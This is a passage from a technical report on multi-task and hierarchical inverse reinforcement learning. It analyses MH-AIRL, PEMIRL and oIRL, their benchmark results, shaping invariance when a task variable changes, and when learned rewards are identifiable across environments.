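For the options, MH-AIRL uses directed information, which measures how much a sequence reveals about another sequence as both unfold. Let z_t be the option at step t, and x_t the action taken under it and the state that follows. Then

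I(x → z | m) = Σ_t [ H(z_t | z_{<t}, m) − H(z_t | x_{≤t}, z_{<t}, m) ]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Each term uses the trajectory only up to step t, whereas ordinary mutual information would also use what happens later. A second encoder, q(z_t | x_{≤t}, z_{<t}, m), estimates the option, and the resulting lower bound gives the policy an extra reward at each step:

log q(z_t | x_{≤t}, z_{<t}, m) − log π_H(z_t | s_t, z_{t−1}, m)

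The extra reward is positive when the encoder gives the chosen option a higher probability after the step than the high-level policy gave it beforehand. Suppose the policy chooses among four options with equal probability, and the encoder then gives the chosen one a probability of 0.9. The extra reward is log(0.9/0.25), or about 1.28. If all four options led to the same action, the encoder could do no better than 0.25, and the extra reward would be zero. It would also be zero if the policy always chose the same option.

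*Directed-Info GAIL* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) had already used directed information to learn subtask policies from unsegmented demonstrations. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal object that its bound leaves out the entropy of the option choice, so a policy can trivially maximise it by always picking the same option, which makes the encoder always right. They also object that Directed-Info GAIL trains its high-level policy first, by behavioural cloning, and keeps it fixed while training the low-level policies.

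The complete objective for MH-AIRL's two policies is

maximise α₁·L_MI + α₂·L_DI + α₃·L_IL

where L_MI and L_DI are the two information terms, L_IL is the expected total of log D − log(1 − D), and the α's are weights that the user tunes.

In MH-AIRL, the information terms train the policies and encoders but not f. Because f learns only from the discriminator's loss, it depends on m and z only as far as they help to separate the expert's data from the policy's. PEMIRL, by contrast, uses the information term to make the reward depend on m (Lemma 2).

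### Inferring the labels during training

The discriminator needs a task variable and a sequence of options for every expert trajectory, but the demonstrations may contain only states and actions. MH-AIRL fills in the missing labels with a procedure modelled on expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing hidden variables and fitting the model to the guesses. One round of training has five steps:

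1. Sample m from the prior, run the two-level policy, and record the options it chooses.
2. Train both encoders to recover m and the options from these trajectories.
3. Use the encoders to sample m and then a sequence of options for each expert trajectory.
4. Update f by training the discriminator on the two sets of labelled trajectories.
5. Update both policies on the weighted objective with HPPO, a two-level version of PPO.

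If the demonstrations already have task or option labels, the corresponding guess in step 3 is unnecessary.

The encoders learn only from the policy's own trajectories, so their inferences about the expert are unreliable until the policy starts to behave like the expert. The option encoder also does not use later steps in the trajectory. An exact version of step 3 would use the whole trajectory, because later steps can show which subtask an ambiguous movement belonged to. Chen, Tamboli and colleagues justify the procedure by treating the encoders' output as the exact distribution, so their argument holds only approximately.

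They say the method's main limitation is its complexity. It uses five networks, and after careful tuning they settled on three policy updates and ten encoder updates for each discriminator update.

### What the learned reward depends on

The learned reward f(s, z⁻, z, a, m) depends on the state, previous option, new option, action and task, and has no potential term. At the optimum, exp f equals the probability that the expert picks option z and action a, so f transfers as poorly as the reward from AIRL's simple form.

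An appendix to the paper proposes a version with a potential term:

f = r(s, z⁻, m) + γh(s′, z, m) − h(s, z⁻, m)

Here r depends on the state, the previous option and the task, but not on the action or the new option. Chen, Tamboli and colleagues state that Fu and colleagues' proof carries over if one replaces the state with the state-option pair, though a variable that changes during the episode complicates shaping invariance. They report no experiment with this version.

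They also did not freeze f and train a new policy on it, with or without a change in the dynamics. One benchmark varies the robot's mass between tasks, but it tests the policy trained on such variations, with m encoding the mass.

### Results on multi-stage tasks

The tasks in all four benchmarks have several stages. HalfCheetah has to follow the speed pattern described above, with a different target speed in each task. A two-legged walker has to reach speeds of 2, 0 and 4 in turn, and its mass differs between tasks. An ant has to pass through an intermediate point on the way to a goal. In the kitchen benchmark, a robot arm has to complete four of seven subtasks, such as moving a kettle or opening a cabinet, in the right order, and there are 24 such sequences. The demonstrations came from people in the kitchen benchmark and from trained policies in the other three.

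MH-AIRL did better than PEMIRL, SMILe and MAML-IL (behavioural cloning with a MAML initialization) on all four tasks, with a larger lead on the two hardest, ant and kitchen. MAML-IL needed demonstrations grouped by task and further demonstrations of each test task, so it did worse despite having more information.

The next table shows the mean total reward on test tasks over five runs. Option-GAIL (Jing et al., 2021) extends GAIL to compare options as well as states and actions, but has no directed information term.

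| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 376.55 | 399.95 | 1,593.17 | 400.00 |
| MH-AIRL | 292.79 | 357.59 | 1,530.82 | 352.59 |
| MH-AIRL with GAIL in place of AIRL | 211.32 | 268.92 | 1,064.78 | 212.13 |
| MH-AIRL without the task variable | 126.85 | 225.48 | 533.80 | 83.97 |
| Option-GAIL | −44.89 | 132.01 | 383.05 | 204.73 |
| Directed-Info GAIL | 56.77 | 225.22 | 328.06 | 131.79 |

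MH-AIRL reaches between 78% and 96% of the expert's score. Removing the task variable, which gives H-AIRL, lowers the score more than replacing AIRL with GAIL does, as one would expect if the policy then has to learn an average over tasks. H-AIRL does worse than both GAIL-based methods in the kitchen and ties with Directed-Info GAIL on the walker, so AIRL with options isn't consistently better than GAIL with options when tasks are mixed.

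The table doesn't isolate the directed information term. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal did this for single tasks, with three runs of each version.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,139.85 | 5,317.56 | 116.00 |
| H-AIRL | 3,501.81 | 4,354.14 | 113.94 |
| H-AIRL without directed information | 1,841.19 | 3,951.41 | 81.58 |

The term clearly helps on the hopper. On the walker and the ant, the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs without the term (631 and 40, respectively), so three runs are weak evidence of a benefit.

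MH-AIRL's test also raises a question, because the policy receives m directly instead of inferring it from a demonstration. In the kitchen, all 24 sequences are equally likely, so if the demonstrations had no task labels, swapping any two values of m in the model would leave every term of the objective unchanged. Nothing would then ensure that a given m leads to the sequence on which the test scores it. PEMIRL's usual test avoids this problem because the encoder that learned the code also supplies it at meta-test. Chen, Tamboli and colleagues say that the demonstrations contain no task variables, but they also say that the robots' states include the task variable. If the recorded states included it too, that would explain the high scores, but the demonstrations would effectively have been labelled.

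### The options it finds, and reusing them

Chen, Tamboli and colleagues examined what the options had learned. In one environment, the expert had reached 100 different goals using only horizontal and vertical movements. MH-AIRL discovered four options, one for each direction, and its high-level policy combined them to reach eight test goals. On the walker, by contrast, the options have to depend on m, because a heavier body needs different movements. Performance dropped when the low-level policy didn't receive m.

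On HalfCheetah, the agent used one option to speed up and another to slow down. The option therefore distinguishes the first acceleration from the braking that follows, but not from the final acceleration. When an agent that is speeding up reaches half the target speed, it should start to brake if it is in the first stage but keep accelerating if it is in the last. The previous option is the same in both cases, so the agent has to rely on another clue, such as its posture. This may partly explain why MH-AIRL falls furthest short of the expert on this benchmark, though the paper doesn't test this.

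Chen, Tamboli and colleagues tested whether skills transfer by using the four directional options to initialise a new two-level policy in two different layouts, a set of rooms and a maze. The policy had no demonstrations and was rewarded only for reaching the goal. Across four difficult goals in each layout, it learned much faster than PPO and DAC, a hierarchical reinforcement learning method, even though both were trained for more episodes. The paper shows this only as learning curves and doesn't state how many episodes were saved.

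This experiment transfers learned movements, not a learned reward. The environment supplies the reward, so someone must be able to detect when the agent has reached the goal. The transferred movements still help with adaptation because training a new policy takes fewer environment steps.

### A separate reward for each option

An earlier single-task method does include a potential term in its main version. Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, give each option ω its own discriminator and its own reward on states:

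f_ω(s, s′) = r_ω(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

All options share the potential V, which estimates the value of a state before the agent has chosen an option. The argument that each r_ω equals the true reward plus a constant, which can differ between options, extends Fu and colleagues' proof. Such differences could matter if the agent chooses its own options, because a larger constant in one option rewards the agent for staying in it.

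Venuto and colleagues trained a policy in the original environment and ran it in the altered one without retraining on the learned rewards. On an ant with one shortened leg, the policy with four options scored 167.1, compared with 134.3 for AIRL and 335.4 for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy with two options scored 122.6, below AIRL, although the paper describes its method as better in both ant tests.

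Options helped more on tasks with obvious stages. When an ant with doubled legs had to push a block aside to reach a goal, the policy with four options scored 0.55 and AIRL scored 0.02, compared with 0.90 for a policy trained on the true reward. These results suggest that policies with options perform better with altered bodies, but they don't test the claim that the rewards are disentangled from the dynamics.

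### Other hierarchical approaches

Several recent hierarchical methods learn policies without inferring a reward. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) takes Option-GAIL's idea of matching options, states and actions and applies it to teams of agents. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) finds skills in recordings that contain only observations. Once action labels are available, it trains a policy for each skill by behavioural cloning and uses reinforcement learning to choose between the skills.

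Other methods do produce rewards for long tasks, but define the subtasks differently. *SPLASH!* (2025) learns a reward from ranked demonstrations and uses options that its designers define in advance. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) gives each option its own reward, based on a person's verbal specification instead of demonstrations.

An older approach splits each demonstration into segments and fits a simple reward to each. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) describes a Bayesian version that explains each segment by a subgoal and infers the number of segments from the data. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes another that detects segment boundaries from changes in how the state evolves. This method also keeps a history of completed subtasks, which would let the HalfCheetah agent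 tell its first acceleration from its last.

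## Does the shaping guarantee survive a task variable?

PEMIRL adds the task variable m to both parts of its reward network, giving r(s, m) + γh(s′, m) − h(s, m). Two results justify the potential term in single-task AIRL, and adding m affects them differently. The first is shaping invariance. The second is a stronger result by Fu and colleagues, that training can recover the true state reward up to a constant.

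Invariance still holds if m stays fixed during an episode. Recovering the reward also requires an encoder that separates the tasks correctly, and even then the reward is known only up to a constant for each task. Derivations without a named source are original to this report.

### When m stays fixed

Suppose m has one value throughout an episode of T steps. The discounted potential terms then add up to

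Σ γᵗ[γh(s_{t+1}, m) − h(s_t, m)] = γᵀh(s_T, m) − h(s₀, m)

where t runs from 0 to T − 1, and all the terms in between cancel. In an endless episode with a bounded h, only −h(s₀, m) remains. The agent's choices don't affect the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount, and the optimal policies for that m are the same with or without h. This holds for any h and also with random dynamics, because the terms cancel along each trajectory. A wrong m̂ gives the agent the wrong goal, but h isn't the cause.

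PEMIRL meets this requirement, because Yu and colleagues keep m fixed in both meta-training and reward adaptation.

An agent could also average the reward over the encoder's distribution q(m|τ) instead of sampling one m̂. The averaged potential, H(s) = E_q[h(s, m)], still depends only on the state, so the shaping terms add up to −H(s₀). This holds only if q comes from the demonstration and doesn't change while the agent acts.

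In a finite episode, the end term γᵀh(s_T, m) remains and depends on where the agent finishes. With γ = 0.99, the factor γᵀ is 0.37 after 100 steps but only 0.007 after 500. After training, h should approximate the value function under the old dynamics. In a short episode of the moved-wall test, this term could therefore reward the agent for finishing at a spot that used to be close to the goal but is now behind the wall. Setting h to zero at the end of every episode removes the term.

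The discount factors also have to match. Yu and colleagues write the policy's objective as an undiscounted sum, but their potential term contains γ. If the objective is taken literally, an extra −(1 − γ)h(s_t, m) remains at every step between the first and the last. These extra terms disappear if the reinforcement learning algorithm discounts rewards by the same γ.

### When m changes during an episode

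Suppose m equals m₁ until step k and m₂ from then on, as it might in a task with two stages. The terms before the switch leave γᵏh(s_k, m₁) − h(s₀, m₁), and the terms after it leave −γᵏh(s_k, m₂). The total is

−h(s₀, m₁) + γᵏ[h(s_k, m₁) − h(s_k, m₂)]

The part in brackets depends on the state at the switch, which the agent can influence. For example, let γ = 0.9 and k = 2, and suppose the agent's first move decides whether it is in state X or Y at step 2.

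| | Through X | Through Y |
|---|---|---|
| True total reward | 10 | 8 |
| h(s₂, m₁) | 1 | 3 |
| h(s₂, m₂) | 4 | 1 |
| Leftover, 0.81 × the difference | −2.43 | 1.62 |
| Total the agent optimizes, without −h(s₀, m₁) | 7.57 | 9.62 |

X is the better choice under the true reward, but Y is better with the leftover included. If a maximum-entropy agent's only choice is its first move, it goes through X in 88% of runs under the true reward and in 11% with the leftover.

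The error also tends to reward unhelpful behavior. If h equals the value function of each stage, the leftover term rewards the agent for switching stages in states that were valuable for the stage it has just finished, and penalizes switching in states that are valuable for the next one. A robot arm that has moved a kettle and must now open a cabinet would earn more from this term by staying near the kettle.

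The leftover would be harmless if h(s, m₁) − h(s, m₂) were the same in every state where the switch can happen and the agent couldn't affect the timing. If the agent controls the timing, even a constant difference matters. With a difference of 2, switching at step 2 adds 1.62 to the total, while switching at step 10 adds 0.70.

The repair is to use the new value of m for the next state:

γh(s′, m′) − h(s, m)

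Here m′ is the task variable at the next step. If the pair (s, m) is treated as the state, the shaping term is an ordinary potential term, so it adds up to −h(s₀, m₀) however often m changes. For the shaping guarantee to hold, the initial m₀ must not depend on the policy.

Chen, Tamboli and colleagues use this form for options in the appendix version of MH-AIRL. The problem doesn't arise in oIRL, because all options share one potential.

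### Recovering the reward for each task

With m fixed, the recovery problem is the same as in single-task AIRL. At the optimum, f equals the expert's advantage for that task, so

r(s, m) + γh(s′, m) − h(s, m) = r*(s, m) + γV*(s′, m) − V*(s, m)

where r* is the true reward and V* the optimal value function. If the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, the argument by Fu and colleagues separates the functions of s from those of s′ and gives

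r(s, m) = r*(s, m) + c(m)
h(s, m) = V*(s, m) + c(m)/(1 − γ)

The constant c(m) can differ between tasks. PEMIRL's tasks all share the same dynamics, so decomposability doesn't have to be checked for each one.

The other conditions become harder to meet. Each value of m must stand for a single task, and training must reach its optimum for every m. This means f must be correct in every state for every task, but demonstrations of a goal in one corner of a maze rarely visit the opposite corner. With a continuous m, most values never occur in training, so the reward for a new goal depends on how well the network interpolates.

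The published PEMIRL paper doesn't contain a recovery theorem for r(s, m). It cites Fu and colleagues' theorem as background, and neither of its own two lemmas concerns recovery. A reviewer of Yu and colleagues' submission refers to a "Theorem 1" that assumes a deterministic environment, but the review doesn't state the theorem.

Experiments haven't filled this gap. Fu and colleagues tested single-task recovery directly, comparing the learned reward with the true one in small random environments with 16 states and four actions. Yu and colleagues describe PEMIRL's rewards as highly correlated with the true ones, but their tables contain only policy scores and numbers of training steps.

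### What the constants can change

Adding a constant to the reward is harmless if every episode has the same length, but if the agent's actions can end an episode, the constant changes the value of continuing.

Suppose an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal ten steps away, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, walking to the goal is worth −6.5 and never arriving is worth −10. Adding c(m) = 1.5 changes the reward to +0.5 per step. Reaching the goal is then worth 3.3 and avoiding it forever is worth 5, so the agent avoids the goal. Because each task has its own constant, the same learned model could lead the agent to one goal and make it avoid another. Training with fixed-length episodes can prevent this, as can treating the end of an episode as a state that also receives a learned reward, including the constant.

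The constants also make it impossible to compare tasks. Suppose a household robot has learned one reward for washing dishes and another for sweeping, and has time for only one chore. The difference between the two total rewards includes c(m₁) − c(m₂) at every step. If that term is 0.1, it adds up to 5 over 50 undiscounted steps, and the robot can't infer its size from separate demonstrations of each chore.

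### Encoders that merge tasks

An encoder that sometimes confuses two tasks brings back the averaging problem of pooled demonstrations, even if it is right most of the time.

In the five-cell example with the reward −(x − c)², if the encoder assigns one in five demonstrations to the wrong goal, the group for cell 2 contains 80% cell-2 demonstrators and 20% cell −2 demonstrators. The best fit moves c from 2 to about 1.05. An agent that follows this reward stops on cell 2 in 23% of runs, compared with 72% for the demonstrators. If the reward instead has a free value for each cell, it keeps two peaks, and the agent goes to the wrong end in about a fifth of its runs.

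In longer tasks, an exact reward may not exist. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that a policy has an exact state-only reward only if a system with one equation per state-action pair and one unknown per state has a solution. The system has a solution for an expert who optimizes a state-only reward, but generally not for a mixture of two such experts. Without a solution, the discriminator can't reach the optimum that the recovery result requires.

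### Encoders that split a task by route

An encoder can also divide one task into several. Suppose all the experts want the same goal, half go left around an obstacle and half go right, and the encoder gives each route its own value of m. Let R(τ) be the true total reward of a trajectory. With deterministic dynamics, the demonstrations of this task have probabilities proportional to exp R(τ). By Bayes' rule, the demonstrations assigned to m then follow

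p(τ|m) ∝ exp( R(τ) + log q(m|τ) )

A reward that reproduces this group has to contain the true reward plus log q(m|τ), which measures how clearly the trajectory belongs to m. If the encoder is 99% sure of the route, switching routes lowers this term by log 99, or about 4.6, so the agent would give up as much as 4.6 units of true reward to keep to the usual side.

The extra term isn't a potential, because it depends on the path and not only on its endpoints. If somebody later blocks the left route, an agent trained with the "left" reward is still penalized for going right. The reward encodes behavior specific to the old environment, which the potential term was supposed to prevent.

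PEMIRL's information term can encourage this kind of split. The model can match the demonstrations perfectly whether each m covers both routes or only one. But if m determines the route, the encoder can recover it exactly, which raises L_info by up to log 2 (about 0.69) for two equally common routes. In Hausman and colleagues' work, an arm with two codes learned two routes to a single target, so an information term can produce such differences in practice.

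Reducing the dimension of m leaves less room to encode habits. PEMIRL's best ablation result came from a one-dimensional m, which is consistent with this, but Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the larger versions encoded anything besides the goal.

### Trading accuracy for information

The information term can change the reward even when the encoder is perfect and the task labels are correct. PEMIRL's multipliers are fixed, so training can favour a reward that matches the demonstrations less closely if it produces more recognizable behaviour.

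Consider two equally common tasks, each with a single choice between the same three outcomes. One outcome is shared by both tasks, and each of the other two is associated with one task. Each expert picks the shared outcome 50% of the time, its own task's outcome 40% of the time, and the other task's outcome 10% of the time. The table shows the model that maximizes the objective for different weights on the information term.

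| | Shared outcome | Own task's outcome | Other task's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Model, information weight 1 | 38% | 60% | 3% |
| Model, information weight 0.1 | 49% | 42% | 9% |

The shared outcome gives the encoder no information about the task, so the information term pushes the model away from it. In a single choice, the learned reward equals the log of these probabilities plus a constant. With a weight of 1, the reward therefore ranks the task's own outcome above the shared one, and an agent that picks the highest-reward outcome chooses wrongly. No constant or potential term can explain this error.

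With the weight of 0.1 used in PEMIRL's experiments, the distortion is small and the ranking stays correct. In a different task, the same weight could reverse the ranking of two outcomes that the expert values almost equally. One could reduce the weight to zero late in training, once the reward depends on m, and check whether the learned reward changes.

### Why a second environment helps

All of this assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the task. Without that restriction, even perfect knowledge of one expert's policy leaves a lot undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v(s), exactly one reward makes the policy optimal with v as its value function:

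r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)|s, a]

This version sets the weight on entropy to 1. One number per state is free, namely v(s).

Observing experts with the same reward under different dynamics can determine v up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives the exact condition for two experts. Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a in one environment. The condition uses a matrix built by placing I − γT_a for the two environments side by side and stacking the results for all actions. With |S| states, the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if this stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

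In 100 runs on random environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. Counting unknowns makes this result plausible. The reward has 90 values. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so one expert's policy supplies 72 independent numbers and leaves 18 values free. A second expert with the same reward supplies another 72 numbers about the same 90 values.

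Adding tasks doesn't help in the same way, because each new task brings its own unknown value function. Five experts with unrelated rewards in one environment supply 360 numbers, but their rewards have 450 values, so 90 remain undetermined, 18 for each task.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses potentials to explain why different dynamics help identify the reward. It notes that two environments fail to identify the reward if one potential in the first and another in the second produce the same shaped reward. An ambiguity therefore remains only if it is a valid shaping term in both.

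In Fu and colleagues' example, action a leads from S to the good state A, and b leads to the bad state B. With one expert, the potential can take any value in each of the three states. Suppose a second expert has the same reward but acts in an environment where the two actions are swapped. For γ below 1, the only potentials that work in both environments give A and B the same value. These potentials cannot make action a look better than b in itself, which rules out the misleading action-based reward. Two free numbers remain. One is the usual constant, and the other shifts reward between S and the other two states, because the agent alternates between S and those states in both environments.

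If the second expert had stayed in the original environment and wanted B instead of A, the demonstrations would not have constrained the first expert's potential at all.

### What the state-only restriction contributes

PEMIRL's training tasks differ in their goals but share the same dynamics, so this variety doesn't reduce the shaping ambiguity for any one goal. Any reduction has to come from restricting the reward to the form r(s, m).

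Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a state-only reward is determined up to a constant. With deterministic dynamics, this holds if and only if the dynamics are decomposable. With random dynamics, decomposability is enough if each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states. They add that Fu and colleagues don't state the role of actions precisely. In an environment with only one action, for example, random transitions could link all the states, but watching the expert would reveal nothing about the reward. The three-state counterexample by Zhang and colleagues also violates the condition on actions.

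Varied tasks could help if their rewards were known to have a common form. Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a 400-state model of a firm's investment. Two environments gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify an unrestricted reward. But when they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the two environments determined it exactly, including the constant. Multi-task AIRL has to learn the common form from the demonstrations, so the features it finds may contain shaping.

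### Constants that no environment removes

Observing each task in many environments still doesn't determine the per-task constants. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward up to a single overall constant if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, as the wind does in a sailing task.

A fixed m fits their definition if we treat it as part of the state, because its next value depends only on its current one. A potential that depends only on m then adds −(1 − γ)Φ(m) to the reward at every step, which is a constant for each task. Learning these constants would require demonstrations in which the expert's actions change m, for example by choosing which chore to do first.

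However, transfer doesn't always require full identification. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learned from two experts works in a third environment exactly when observing an expert there would add no information about the reward. They tested this in a 400-state grid world where random wind pushes the agent. The learned reward never matched the true one up to a constant, but with four experts, each acting under a different wind distribution, it produced optimal policies for new distributions.

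A time limit can sometimes replace a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward doesn't change over time and the final reward is known, the way an expert's behaviour changes as time runs out can determine the reward up to a constant. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and its actions must lead to sufficiently varied paths. PEMIRL can't use this information because its policy π(a|s, m) doesn't take the remaining time as an input.

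### When the environments are too similar

These results assume that the experts' policies are known exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, two environments can satisfy the rank condition and still be too similar to be useful.

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states and two actions, where the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in state 0 changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but when β is tiny, the experts in both environments choose almost at random, so their behaviour is also nearly optimal for the opposite of the true reward.

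The mistake matters in a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1. With γ = 0.9, a maximum-entropy agent with the true reward stays there 66% of the time, but an agent with the opposite reward stays 36%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank condition with principal angles, which measure how different the shaping terms of two environments are. The rank condition only requires that the two sets of shaping terms share nothing but constants. If the angle between them is small, some shaping terms in one environment are almost valid in the other, and small errors in the estimated policies can add a lot of shaping to the reward. A larger angle limits how much these errors can add. They also give an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a reward under which all K experts are within ε of optimal, in a number of steps proportional to K²/ε².

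For a multi-task method, the most useful extra data would be demonstrations of the same task under clearly different dynamics. A suitable reward network would be

f = r(s, m) + γh(s′, m, e) − h(s, m, e)

where e identifies the environment. The potential needs e as an input because the value function depends on the dynamics, while r must not have access to it.

The encoder would also have to assign each task the same m in every environment. Otherwise, information about the dynamics could enter r through m. Chen, Tamboli and colleagues let one task variable describe differences in both the reward and the dynamics. This suits a policy that has to handle both, but r(s, m) can then change whenever the dynamics do, so the demonstrations no longer show one reward in several environments.
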